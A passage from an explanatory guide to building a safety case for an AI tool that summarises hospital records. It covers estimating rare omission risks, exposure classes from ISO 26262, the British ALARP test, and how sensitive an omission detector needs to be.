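Clustered records are not independent. If the 3,000 records belong to 1,000 patients who each had three operations, a bleomycin history will usually appear in all three of a patient's records or in none. The hospital effectively has 1,000 independent cases, and the bound is 3 in 1,000.

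Weaker clustering also reduces the information in a sample, and statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect*, a statistics tutorial, gives the formula as 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of records in each cluster and r is the correlation between records in the same cluster. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which Franco, Little and colleagues (2018) use in their study of confidence intervals for small proportions in surveys. Suppose the 3,000 records come from 30 clinics with 100 records each, and r is only 0.02. The design effect is 2.98, so the records give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A sample with no cases gives no way to estimate r, so the hospital has to use a value estimated for something similar and more common, such as a history of any chemotherapy.

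A sample can also leave out the patients who matter most. Three thousand records from an orthopaedic unit could easily contain no bleomycin, while cancer surgeons in the same hospital see it every month. Even a sample from the whole hospital may include very few cancer patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies within subgroups. If only 150 of the 3,000 records are from cancer surgery, the upper bound for those patients is 3/150, or 2%.

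Omission rates can also vary between departments, so a hospital can't assume that a rate measured in one applies to the others. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study from a Dutch academic hospital, the median completeness score for AI-written summaries was 5 out of 5 in orthopaedics and dentistry and between 4.0 and 4.5 elsewhere.

The search may miss cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who find a count of zero to ask how thorough the detection methods were. A search for "bleomycin" would miss the hernia patient, whose letter listed the treatment only as "BEP", and patients whose records list only ABVD, a combination for Hodgkin lymphoma that includes bleomycin. Clegg and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their demonstration, where the record used "arterial oxygen saturation" and the model's brief used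 "SpO₂", one of several variants in use. They note that a list of synonyms helps only if testing on the full range of inputs shows that the system uses it.

If the hospital knows roughly what share of true cases its search finds, it can correct the bound by dividing by that share. For example, if the search finds half of them, a bound of below 1 in 1,000 becomes below 1 in 500.

Some information may be missing from the searched system, and adding synonyms to the search would not find it. *The Completeness of the Operating Room Data*, a study of 33,684 observations from one Finnish care district, found gaps that arose partly because some procedures, such as those in cardiology, had no anaesthesia information system and staff documented them elsewhere.

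### Bounds inside the chain

The hospital can reasonably put an upper bound into the harm formula for one factor. But if it uses a pessimistic value for each of the four probabilities, and each is twice the best estimate, the result will be sixteen times the best estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, warn that pessimism compounds this way. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, add that trying to be conservative can backfire when the bounds are used in later decisions. For example, a hospital could spend its safety budget on a rare item that looks dangerous only because nobody has measured it well, and neglect a common one.

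Quigley and colleagues propose a best estimate of 2/(5n) when an event has not occurred in n observations. For 3,000 records this gives 1 in 7,500, far below the upper bound of 1 in 1,000. In one of their examples, a hospital had two incidents in about 500 feeding tube insertions, a rate of 0.4%. It then required a radiology consultant to check an X-ray of each tube before use, and the next 125 insertions went without incident. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 2.4%, which is too high to show any improvement. Their formula gives 0.32%, which they take to suggest that the risk has fallen.

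A run of 125 insertions without incident is too short to show that the X-ray check made a difference. At the old rate of 0.4%, such a run would happen about 61% of the time. A best estimate of the rate is useful for ranking items in the hazard log, but a claim such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients" needs the upper bound.

### Rates per item and rates per case

The harm formula deals with one critical item at a time, but a patient can have several. Suppose a record contains ten and the tool keeps each one 95% of the time. If the omissions are independent, the chance that a summary includes all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The supplier's claim that the tool retains 95% of critical items would be true, even though about four in ten summaries would lack at least one. For 95% of summaries to include all ten, the tool would have to keep each item about 99.5% of the time.

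The same gap appears in ordinary hospital data. The Finnish study found the operating room data 98% complete overall, but found omissions in 34% of the data for surgical visits.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave language models up to ten simple instructions at once, such as including a keyword or using bullet points. They measured the rate per instruction, which is the share of all instructions the model followed, and the rate per task, which is the share of tasks in which it followed every instruction. Across ten models from 2024 and early 2025, the rate per task fell steadily as the number of instructions grew. *SWE-IF* (2025) found the same in programming, where most advanced models completed fewer than half of the tasks in full once there were three or more instructions.

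Harada and colleagues also found that the rate per instruction fell somewhat as they added instructions. A hospital that measures 95% retention with five critical items in the prompt therefore can't assume it will still get 95% with forty.

The assumption of independence is often wrong as well. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested teams of AI models on a game in which they cut wires by following a manual. Teams succeeded 79% of the time when they had to make one cut. If cuts were independent, teams would succeed at five cuts 31% of the time. They actually succeeded 52% of the time, because a team that had worked out how to make one cut could reuse the method for the rest.

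Omissions could also cluster because the tool never receives a particular letter and so loses every item that appears only in that letter. If the tool retains each of ten items 95% of the time, the share of complete summaries could be as high as 95%, if omissions always happen together, or as low as 50%, if no summary ever has more than one. The average is 0.5 omissions per summary either way, so the hospital can add up the harm estimates for different items without assuming that omissions are independent, though it will count a patient twice if two omissions both cause harm. The hospital has to measure the share of complete summaries, because it can't calculate it from the item rates alone.

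Averages per case don't give that share either. In a blinded review of 25 admissions, clinicians confirmed a mean of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary among those flagged by Lin and colleagues' detector, and 3.3 among those flagged by a pipeline of language models. The mean doesn't show how many summaries were complete, and it depends on the detection method.

### RAGuard and the missing safety clauses

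A test on wind-turbine maintenance shows how much the two kinds of rate can differ. *RAGuard* (Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves passages from documents and gives them to a language model along with a technician's question. Such systems usually draw all their passages from one index, but RAGuard keeps safety documents in a separate index and reserves some places among the retrieved passages for them, for example seven out of ten. A variant called SafetyClamp also reserves places for each type of document, but it retrieves a larger pool and fills any remaining places with the best matches from either index.

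Walker and colleagues wrote 100 maintenance questions and listed the clauses each one required from two sets of regulations, on work equipment and work at height. They measured safety recall, which the paper defines as the chance of retrieving at least one required safety clause. With the best retrieval method, the ordinary system scored about 4%, RAGuard about 52% and SafetyClamp about 44%. But RAGuard retrieved every required clause for only 7% of questions, and SafetyClamp for 6%. Reserving places guarantees that the model receives some safety passages, but they may not be the ones the job requires. For example, a technician could see the rule about inspecting a ladder but not the one about isolating the power, and could still die.

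The paper's table of tuning results also gives much higher figures, with a safety recall of 92% for RAGuard and 95% for SafetyClamp. Walker and colleagues don't explain the gap. They say they chose the best settings on 100 questions and then kept them fixed, so a switch to harder questions doesn't seem to be the reason. The 52% is also puzzling, because the exact figure is 51.75% and a yes-or-no score on 100 questions can only be a whole percentage. The calculation probably gave partial credit somewhere. The 7% is the most clearly defined figure and the one that matters to someone who needs all the clauses.

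The experiment measured only retrieval, so none of these figures is an omission rate for the model's answers. The model might omit a retrieved clause from its answer, or include a rule from its training that the search failed to find. Walker and colleagues leave the effect on answers to future work. Clegg and colleagues go further than the experiment did when they cite RAGuard as evidence that omissions in a model's output persist "despite being substantially reduced".

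The test also gives no estimate of exposure, because Walker and colleagues paired every question with safety clauses. A wind turbine operator would have to find out how often its technicians ask questions that need a safety clause, then check the model's answers to those questions for every required clause.

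## Decide whether low exposure is enough

With 100 exposed patients and 0.1 harms a year, bleomycin looks like a good candidate for a low-exposure argument. But a small number does not by itself show that a risk is acceptable. Two established approaches can help the invented hospital decide. Car makers use a standard that requires less rigorous engineering for rarer situations. Under British law, whoever creates a risk must reduce it until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

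### Exposure classes for road vehicles

ISO 26262 is the car industry's international standard for functional safety, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) applies the second edition to driver assistance on American city buses and reproduces the standard's main tables.

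An analyst pairs a hazard, such as unwanted acceleration, with a situation, such as a junction full of pedestrians, and rates the pair on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive, or fatal ones).
- **Controllability** runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and is the likelihood of being in that situation when the hazard occurs.

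Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. Level D requires the most rigorous design, which can include duplicate components or separate monitors. Below A, the company's ordinary quality management is enough. At the highest severity and the lowest controllability, the level depends on exposure like this:

| Exposure class | Probability of the situation | Integrity level at S3 and C3 |
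|---|---|---|
| E4 | High | D |
| E3 | Medium | C |
| E2 | Low | B |
| E1 | Very low | A |
| E0 | Incredible | None |

Each step down in exposure lowers the requirement by one level. For the worst hazards, a situation of very low probability (E1) still gets level A, so engineers have to follow the standard's process for it. But if drivers can control the hazard slightly better (C2), or the victims would probably survive (S2), an E1 situation needs only ordinary quality management.

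The rating in the matrix depends only on the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives quality management. A drop in exposure from E4 to E3 therefore reduces the requirement by the same amount as a drop in severity from S3 to S2.

The standard doesn't cover hospital software, but its logic also applies there. Missing a patient's bleomycin history can kill the patient, which corresponds to S3. Becker and colleagues illustrate C2 with a hazard that 90–99% of trained drivers could avert. Staff in the invented hospital catch only 80% of omissions, which points to C3. Blood thinners appear in 30% of records, so they would be rated E4 and get level D. Bleomycin appears in 1 record in 1,000, so it would get level A or B, depending on whether the analyst calls that probability "very low" or "low".

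One of the two exposure errors the bus study describes is defining a situation so narrowly that it almost never happens, which lowers the integrity level without making anyone safer. If the hospital divided its 100 bleomycin patients among 20 types of operation, each type would have about five patients a year and look negligible, but the total across all types would still be 0.1 harms.

A low average can also hide high local exposure. Few vehicles cross railway tracks often, but a bus with a level crossing on its route does so on every trip. Becker and colleagues found no guidance in the standard on how to rate such a case. They used national averages and engineering judgement because their study did not concern a particular route. In a hospital, exposure is similarly concentrated on a cancer surgeon's operating list.

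### Gross disproportion in British law

*Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) concerned a timberman at a Welsh colliery who died when the side of an underground road fell on him. The law required the Board, as the mine's owner, to secure the roof and sides of every such road unless this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that supporting this road would mean supporting every road in every mine, which would cost too much. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because only some roads needed support and the Board had never worked out which.

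Lord Justice Asquith said that, before the accident, the owner should have weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner can leave the risk alone only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still uses this test. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance for its own staff, explains that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The presumption is that an organisation will adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefit is worth in money.

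HSE has no formula for how much more than the benefit of a measure an organisation must be willing to spend, but it lists some rules of thumb from its nuclear inspectors. The inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. Low exposure therefore reduces both the benefit of a measure and the multiple of that benefit that the organisation must be willing to spend.

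HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Over the plant's 25-year life, preventing the explosion is worth about £9,300 in avoided casualties. If the company is expected to spend up to ten times the benefit, it might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. The low probability makes this sum small for an accident that would kill 20 people, but the sum is still not zero.

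According to the HSE checklist, a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk, so a hospital also can't defend one by showing that every remedy is expensive. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes the usual division of risks into three regions: unacceptable, broadly acceptable, and a middle region where a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

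The law is less settled than the arithmetic makes it look. The trade magazine SHP points out that *Edwards* was a civil claim for personal injury that predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on what the test requires. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major industrial hazards, says the 1974 Act covers risks to employees "and others", which is broad enough to include patients. A real hospital would need legal advice on which regulator and which test apply to its tool, particularly if the tool counts as a medical device. Some device rules require risks to be reduced as far as possible, without the allowance for gross disproportion.

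### A text search for "bleomycin"

Suppose the invented hospital could add a text search to its summariser. The search would add a warning whenever a record contains "bleomycin" but the summary doesn't. It would cost £2,000 a year, including staff time spent on its warnings. This figure and the other costs below are invented, but the values for deaths and injuries come from the HSE checklist.

In 2003 prices, HSE valued preventing a death at £1,336,800 and a permanently incapacitating injury at £207,200. Eliminating 0.1 harms a year would be worth £133,680 a year if every harm was a death, or £20,720 if every harm was a permanently incapacitating injury. Today's values would be higher.

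The search would not prevent every harm. It can't find the hernia patient, whose letter says "BEP", and the summariser may lose the drug most often in records where a search would miss it too. But even if the search prevented only one harm in ten, its benefit would be worth £13,368 or £2,072 a year. Both figures are higher than the cost of the search, so the hospital couldn't claim that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

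A low-exposure argument that left out the search would therefore probably fail the British test, even though exposure is low. The hospital's best reply would be that the search prevents too little harm to matter. HSE accepts that a risk may already be ALARP when a further reduction would be marginal, but its example is a measure with very high costs. When a measure is cheap and reduces the risk significantly, HSE normally expects the organisation to adopt it.

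Searching for that one word may not be enough either. Adding "BEP" and "ABVD" to the search would take a few minutes. When several options take a reasonable amount of money or effort, HSE expects the organisation to choose the one that leaves the least risk.

Suppose instead that a nurse spent ten minutes rereading each of the 100,000 records, at £40 an hour. This would cost about £667,000 a year. If the bleomycin harms were all permanent injuries, that would be 32 times the value of preventing them, and the hospital could reasonably rule the measure out. If they were all deaths, the cost would be only five times the benefit. That still exceeds the factor of 2 for low public risks, but HSE warns that the inputs to such a calculation can be wrong by a factor of three or more, so the argument for ruling the measure out would not be convincing.

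Rereading only some of the records could change the result again. If 5,000 of the patients have a history of cancer, rereading their records would cost about £33,000. Provided this caught nearly all the bleomycin cases, the cost would be about a quarter of the benefit if the harms were deaths and 1.6 times the benefit if they were permanent injuries. Costing a reread of every record repeats the Coal Board's mistake of costing supports for every road instead of only the ones that needed them.

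The hospital must also count every other harm a measure would prevent. A nurse who reread all 100,000 records would notice missing blood thinners too. Those omissions cause 30 harms a year, and preventing them would be worth at least £6.2 million, so the full reread looks wasteful only if the hospital considers bleomycin alone.

### When a low-exposure argument holds

Once the hospital has adopted the cheap measures, it can still argue that exposure makes the remaining bleomycin risk acceptable. The argument holds only if:

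- the severity has a limit, or the total harm is tolerable
- the hospital has measured exposure instead of assuming it
- something enforces the limits on how people use the tool
- the safety case states which changes would reopen it

**Severity and total harm.** Low exposure limits the harm even if the summariser and the staff both fail every time. The invented hospital would then have 10 harms a year from bleomycin, compared with 3,000 from blood thinners. Low exposure keeps the total small here because each omission endangers only one patient. But a warning missing from a maintenance manual could kill a whole crew, and HSE gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once.

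The total also grows with the number of items. Suppose the hazard log has forty critical items, each as rare and as dangerous as bleomycin. Each causes 0.1 harms a year and seems to qualify for a low-exposure argument, but together they cause 4. If the items occur independently, about 1 patient in 25 has at least one of them. HSE tells organisations to consider hazards together instead of in isolation, so the hospital should add up the harms from all the items before it accepts the risk from any of them.

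The argument for low exposure has to rest on a count of the hospital's own patients or, if a sample contained no cases, on the upper bound for how common the item could be. An anaesthetist who says "we hardly ever see bleomycin" is relying on memory, which leaves out patients whose bleomycin history nobody noticed. Until somebody has counted an item, the hospital should treat it as common.

Suppose 80 of the 100 bleomycin patients come for cancer surgery, and the hospital decides not to use the summariser for them. Exposure falls to 20 patients and harm to 0.02 a year. If the only control is a memo, busy staff may ignore it. If they use the tool for a quarter of the excluded patients, exposure doubles to 40. The software would enforce the limit better by refusing to summarise any record linked to a cancer operation and logging every attempt to override the refusal.

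A summary can come into wider use without anyone deciding that it should. One written for surgery stays in the record, and a doctor in intensive care may read it when deciding how much oxygen to give. The hospital's exposure estimate covers only operations, so it doesn't count this use. Either the software has to restrict who can see the summary, or the hospital has to include the new readers in its estimate.

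The hospital should review the argument when its number of bleomycin patients rises well above 100 a year, rather than wait for an injury. If a new cancer unit raised the number to 400, the expected harm would rise to 0.4 injuries a year, but about two years in three would still pass without one. The hospital can set a limit on the annual patient count that triggers the review. A count that averages 100 varies by about 10 from chance alone, so a count above 130 would be a reasonable sign that the patient mix has changed.

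Other changes can undermine the argument even if the count stays the same. New research could show that the harm is more likely than doctors thought, in which case HSE would expect stronger controls. A new detector could make a check cheap enough to be reasonably practicable. The safety case should name these changes and who must act on them, and leave monitoring details to the post-release plan.

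### The dispute over exposure credit

Critics object that lowering the safety requirement for rare situations relies on guesswork. Synopsys, which sells software tools to car makers, complains that integrity levels depend on words such as "usually" and "unlikely", and asks whether black ice is as probable in Tahiti as in Canada. The engineering body SAE has published guidance to make the ratings more consistent, but the current edition, *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), covers only collision hazards from systems that control a vehicle's motion.

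The guesses are also generally most uncertain for unlikely events with severe consequences, according to HSE. In its chemical plant example, the probability of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, which nobody can check by watching one plant. If the explosion were really ten times as likely, it would justify spending £930,000 instead of £93,000.

A second objection is that a low average risk can be unfair to the people at highest risk. The average risk across all operations is 1 in a million, but a patient who has had bleomycin still faces a risk of 1 in 1,000. HSE partly supports this objection, because its guidance is that organisations should assess the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard.

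Defenders reply that effort goes to the wrong risks without some sense of proportion. HSE argues that requiring organisations to formally address every hazard would impose an "excessive and largely useless burden". Habli and colleagues include proportionality to risk among the long-established safety norms that AI safety cases should follow.

The invented hospital's figures support the defenders here. If a nurse checks 1,000 randomly chosen summaries for missing bleomycin, she can expect to prevent at most 0.001 harms. Checking them for missing blood thinners could prevent up to 0.3. A hospital that split its effort equally between the two checks would devote half to about 0.3% of the harm.

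But this comparison applies only when the hospital looks through records without knowing which patients have the item. Once the hospital knows that a patient has had bleomycin, checking that patient's summary prevents as much expected harm as checking the summary of a patient on blood thinners, because both face the same 1 in 1,000 risk. Low exposure is a good reason to limit the effort spent finding patients with rare items, but the hospital still has good reason to check the summaries of those a quick search has already found.

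The complaint that exposure estimates are guesswork is also weaker when the hospital can count how often an item appears. A car maker has to predict where millions of drivers will go, whereas the hospital can search last year's records. If an item appears only in scanned letters, the critics have the stronger case, and the hospital should not claim low exposure until someone has read a sample of the letters.

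### A decision table

The table below is the author's illustration and does not come from any standard. Its boundaries of 1 in 500 and 1 in 20 are arbitrary, and a real hospital would have to justify its own. "Low exposure" means that the safety case may rely on a low-exposure argument if it meets all four conditions above. "Detection" means that the safety case must show that something will catch the omission or otherwise stop it from causing harm. Every cell assumes that the hospital has already adopted any cheap measure. An item that nobody has counted belongs in the right-hand column.

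| Worst plausible harm from one omission | Under 1 in 500 records | 1 in 500 to 1 in 20 | Over 1 in 20, or not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience or delay | Low exposure | Low exposure | Low exposure only if the total is tolerable |
| Temporary injury | Low exposure | Low exposure only if the total is tolerable | Detection |
| Death or permanent incapacity of one patient | Low exposure (bleomycin, with the text search) | Detection | Detection (blood thinners) |
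| Death or permanent incapacity of several people | Detection | Detection | Detection, or do not use the tool for this task |

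## Decide when a detector is needed and what it must achieve

The decision table puts blood thinners under "Detection", and omitting them leads to 30 harms a year in the invented hospital. Suppose the hospital decides that these omissions should cause no more harm than omitted bleomycin does, which is 0.1 a year. It then has to prevent 299 of every 300 harms.

An omission that can't hurt anyone doesn't need to be detected, so high exposure alone doesn't establish the need for an assured detector, contrary to the rule from Clegg and colleagues. The Safety Critical Systems Club, an association for people who work in system safety, publishes a catalogue of reusable safety arguments that allows for this. For a hazardous software failure, including an omission, whoever writes the safety case can argue that the failure is absent, that something handles it, or both. Other software, hardware or some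 other part of the system can handle it, so a detector is only one option.

### Protecting the patient without a detector

The hospital could stop relying on the language model to report blood thinners. An ordinary program would read the prescription list and copy every blood thinner into a box at the top of the summary. Engineers can read such a program line by line and test it, and it does the same thing every time.

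The hospital would still have to prove that the program finds the blood thinner in nearly every record that mentions one. Suppose 2% of these patients, or 600 a year, have the drug recorded only in a letter, where the program misses it. The summariser omits it for 30 of them, and staff fail to notice six of those omissions, which leads to 0.6 harms a year, six times the hospital's limit. To meet the limit of 0.1, the program has to find the drug for 299 of every 300 patients on blood thinners. This target is as demanding as any for a detector, but the hospital can check it by comparing its prescription list with a sample of full records. It should also label an empty box "none on the prescription list", because a reader could take "none" to mean that the patient takes no blood thinners.

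Some facts can't be copied from a field. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical way to keep them in a summary. A model scores every sentence in the source for importance, and the summary is made up of the whole sentences that reach a cut-off.

To set the cut-off, people mark the important sentences in n sample documents, and the team records the lowest score among each document's important sentences. If the cut-off is the lowest of these n scores, every sample document keeps all its important sentences. A new document of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 documents by this score, so the chance that it ranks last and loses an important sentence is 1/(n + 1). This is the smallest error rate for which the theorem holds. A higher cut-off gives shorter summaries and more errors.

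Kuwahara and colleagues used 100 sample documents, so the lowest omission rate they could guarantee is 1 in 101. That rate would allow 297 omissions and about 5.9 harms a year among the hospital's 30,000 patients on blood thinners. To limit harms to 0.1 a year, the hospital could allow only five omissions, or 1 in 6,000, so clinicians would have to mark up 5,999 records of such patients.

The summaries would also be long. In transcripts of company earnings calls, where 10% of sentences were important, the best scoring model removed only 37% of the text, even at a lenient setting that let one summary in five lose more than a fifth of its important sentences. The guarantee also no longer holds if a language model rewrites the extract to make it read smoothly. In the team's test, rewriting reduced the share of summaries that met the target, though the results were still much better than when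 a model was just asked to summarise and keep the important content.

Another option is to give the anaesthetist a way to learn the fact without relying on the summary. The sticker on the front of the paper notes did this, because it was there whatever anyone wrote in a summary. For blood thinners, a nurse could phone every patient a week before surgery and ask what medicines they take. The hospital would have to show that the nurse doesn't work from the summary, that the answer reaches the anaesthetist in time, and that patients answer correctly. If the calls caught 95% of the omissions that other checks miss, 1.5 harms a year would remain.

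The hospital must also avoid counting the call twice. Its estimate that staff notice 80% of omissions may already include what nurses learn by phone. If so, the call adds no protection beyond that 80%, and the figure is still 30 harms a year.

Excluding patients on blood thinners from the summarisation tool would require identifying them first, and would remove 30% of the tool's work. A hospital that could identify 299 of every 300 such patients could instead print the drug on their summaries.

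Narrowing the summary's purpose would be better. The tool could leave out all medicines and print an instruction to consult the prescription list. Every reader would then know that the medicines are missing. The hospital would have to show that anaesthetists open the list and that the list is complete.

None of these measures works when a fact appears only in free text, nobody can list its possible wordings beforehand, no other person knows it, and the task depends on it. Suppose an anaesthetist struggled to place a breathing tube eight years ago and described this in a typed note. The patient was unconscious and may never have heard about it. A text search would find some phrasings and miss others. Every later general anaesthetic depends on the fact, so the hospital can't restrict the tool to tasks that don't need it without giving up the tool. The hospital has to either detect the omission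 or have someone read the record.

### When the safety case relies on the detector

A hospital could install a detector as an extra without changing its safety case, and even a mediocre one might do some good. Once the safety case includes the claim "omissions are detected and handled", the detector becomes a safety component, and the hospital needs evidence that it works, as it would for an alarm on a ventilator. If that claim is the whole argument, the case includes no other safeguard against the hazard when the detector misses an omission.

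The detector can also make staff check less carefully. Clegg and colleagues demonstrate a system in which several AI agents review one another's work, and suggest that an anaesthetist who knows this might assume the result has no critical errors or omissions. Staff in the invented hospital could make a similar assumption. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 90% of real omissions, so it misses 150 of the 1,500 omissions a year. If staff still notice 80% of these, 3 harms a year remain. If staff stop looking because no flag appeared, 15 remain. If staff relied completely on a detector with 80% sensitivity, 30 harms a year would remain, the same number as before the hospital bought it.

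### One miss in 300

The target follows from the harm the hospital will tolerate and the harm it would have without a detector:

**allowed miss rate = tolerable harms ÷ harms without a detector = 0.1 ÷ 30 = 1 in 300**

The detector must therefore flag at least 299 of every 300 omitted blood thinners, a sensitivity of 99.67%. The last column of the table shows what happens if staff come to rely entirely on the detector. All the figures are invented.

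| Sensitivity | Omissions the detector misses | Harms a year if staff notice 80% of those | Harms a year if staff notice none |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1,500 | 30 | 150 |
| 80% | 300 | 6 | 30 |
| 90% | 150 | 3 | 15 |
| 99% | 15 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 99.67% | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 99.93% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

A detector with 90% sensitivity leaves 30 times as much harm as one with 99.67%, though a supplier could describe both as having "high accuracy". If the hospital can't show that staff will keep checking, the last column applies and the target tightens to 1 miss in 1,500.

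The safety case has to defend the limit of 0.1 harms a year. Someone could reasonably argue for a looser one, because with 90% sensitivity a patient on blood thinners would face a risk of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the risk that a bleomycin patient faces. But three patients on blood thinners would still come to harm each year. Preventing 2.9 of those 3 harms would be worth about £600,000 a year at the British regulator's 2003 value for a permanently incapacitating injury. The hospital could therefore justify stopping at 90% only if going further would be very expensive.

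Improving other parts of the system relaxes the detector's target. If the supplier halves the summariser's omission rate, the detector can miss 1 in 150 omissions, provided the remaining ones are no harder to find. If the copying program reliably covers nine in ten of the patients on blood thinners, the rest account for 3 harms a year, and the detector can miss 1 in 30. Such improvements may well be cheaper than finding a detector that misses only 1 in 300.

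The target gets stricter as use grows. Across fifty hospitals of the same size, a detector that met the 1-in-300 target would still leave 5 harms a year. A supplier that wanted no more than 0.1 harms a year in total would need a miss rate of 1 in 15,000.

The target covers both detection and how staff handle the flags. If the detector flags every omission but staff wrongly dismiss 1% of the flags, fifteen omissions get through, three times the five that the hospital can accept.

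The hospital also needs to know the detector's false alarm rate, because a detector that flagged every summary would have 100% sensitivity and be useless. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 10% of the 98,500 summaries that do not omit a blood thinner. Staff would get 9,850 false flags a year and at most 1,500 correct ones, so about 87% of flags would be wrong. Before choosing a detector, the hospital should decide how many flags its staff can properly investigate.

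### How older industries treat a checker

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, rates a device that acts only when something else goes wrong by its **probability of failure on demand**, the chance that it fails to act when needed. Each omission is a demand on the detector, so the detector's miss rate is its probability of failure on demand. The standard's lowest integrity level covers probabilities from 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10, and the next level covers 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100. A detector with 90% sensitivity misses 1 in 10 omissions, so it doesn't reach the lowest level, while a miss rate of 1 in 300 falls within the second.

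The hospital shouldn't claim the second level, though. Those bands apply to functions that face at most one demand a year, and this detector faces 1,500 a year. For more frequent demands, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. Five misses a year is about one every 1,750 hours, and the lowest level allows fewer than one every 100,000 hours. Claiming a level also requires evidence about how well engineers designed the device, which a miss rate doesn't provide.

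ISO 26262, the car standard with the exposure classes, also defines two useful terms. **Diagnostic coverage** is the share of a hardware part's failures that a safety mechanism detects or controls, which is close to what sensitivity means for omissions. A **latent fault** is one that neither a safety mechanism nor the driver detects, and it causes harm only when another fault occurs. A broken warning circuit is an example, because the car drives normally until a second fault occurs and the driver gets no warning.

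A detector can have latent faults too. Suppose a software update stops scanned letters from reaching it. It raises fewer flags, and everyone assumes that the summariser has improved. If the detector stopped working for a month, about 125 omissions would go unflagged and the expected harm would be 2.5 injuries, as many as the hospital's limit allows in 25 years. Cars deal with this problem by testing safety mechanisms when the driver starts the engine. The hospital could test the detector at the start of each day with a few seeded omissions, made by deleting a known drug from a complete summary, and stop relying on the detector if it fails to flag them.

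In layer of protection analysis, chemical engineers estimate how often a dangerous event begins and multiply that by the chance that each protective layer fails, as the hospital does in its harm formula. A layer counts only if it is effective at preventing the harm, auditable, and independent of the other layers and of whatever started the event.

The independence requirement is the hardest for an omission detector to meet. A detector that receives the same shortened text as the summariser can't detect the omission of a letter that neither received, and such shared misses need a separate test. Staff who check less carefully when they see no flag aren't independent either, so multiplying the detector's miss rate by their usual 20% miss rate would underestimate the harm. To be effective, a flag has to arrive while the anaesthetist can still change the plan. The system must also be auditable,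 which means storing each summary with its source, the detector's version and its verdict, so that someone can later check whether the verdict was right.

### Qualifying the tools that look for errors

Aircraft and car makers have also had to decide how far to trust software that tests other software. A testing tool isn't installed in the aircraft or car, but *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (2013) explains that an undetected failure in the tool can mask an error in the system under test.

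In aviation, DO-178C covers this for airborne software and DO-330 for the tools. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises both as an acceptable way, though not the only way, to meet American airworthiness rules. The two documents grade a tool by what its mistakes could do and by how critical the aircraft software is, from level A (most critical) to level D. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, and the testing company Rapita Systems describe the grades, which run from 1 (most evidence required) to 5 (least).

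| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, when the team uses its result to justify cutting other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work cut | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The same checker can therefore need more evidence at one company than at another, depending on what each company stops doing because of it. Similarly, a hospital's detector needs stronger evidence if management cites it as a reason for nurses to stop reading the records.

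Pothon describes an arrangement much like a summariser with a detector, in which a team may use an unqualified program to generate aircraft code if a qualified checker verifies the output. The safety argument can then rest on the checker when nobody can vouch for the generator. But he notes that this arrangement has worked for outputs that a team can define completely in advance, such as configuration data. More complex outputs, such as source code generated from design models, also need human review. Teams that work this way can't cut back their other testing as they could with a qualified generator. A patient summary seems much closer to the more complex outputs.

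*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) explains that ISO 26262 requires car makers to qualify a tool whenever a safety work product relies on it. Car makers ask a similar pair of questions about the tool. They first ask whether it could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and then how confident they are that something would prevent or detect its malfunction. Siemens describes this confidence as high, medium or anything lower. But if confidence is high, even a tool whose mistakes matter needs no qualification.

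Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification*, part of the manual for its software testing tool, applies the test to that tool. A hazard and operability study found that most uses had at least one possible error for which confidence was neither high nor medium, so the tool was placed in the most demanding of the three classes. An omission detector would belong in the same class if nobody reread the records.

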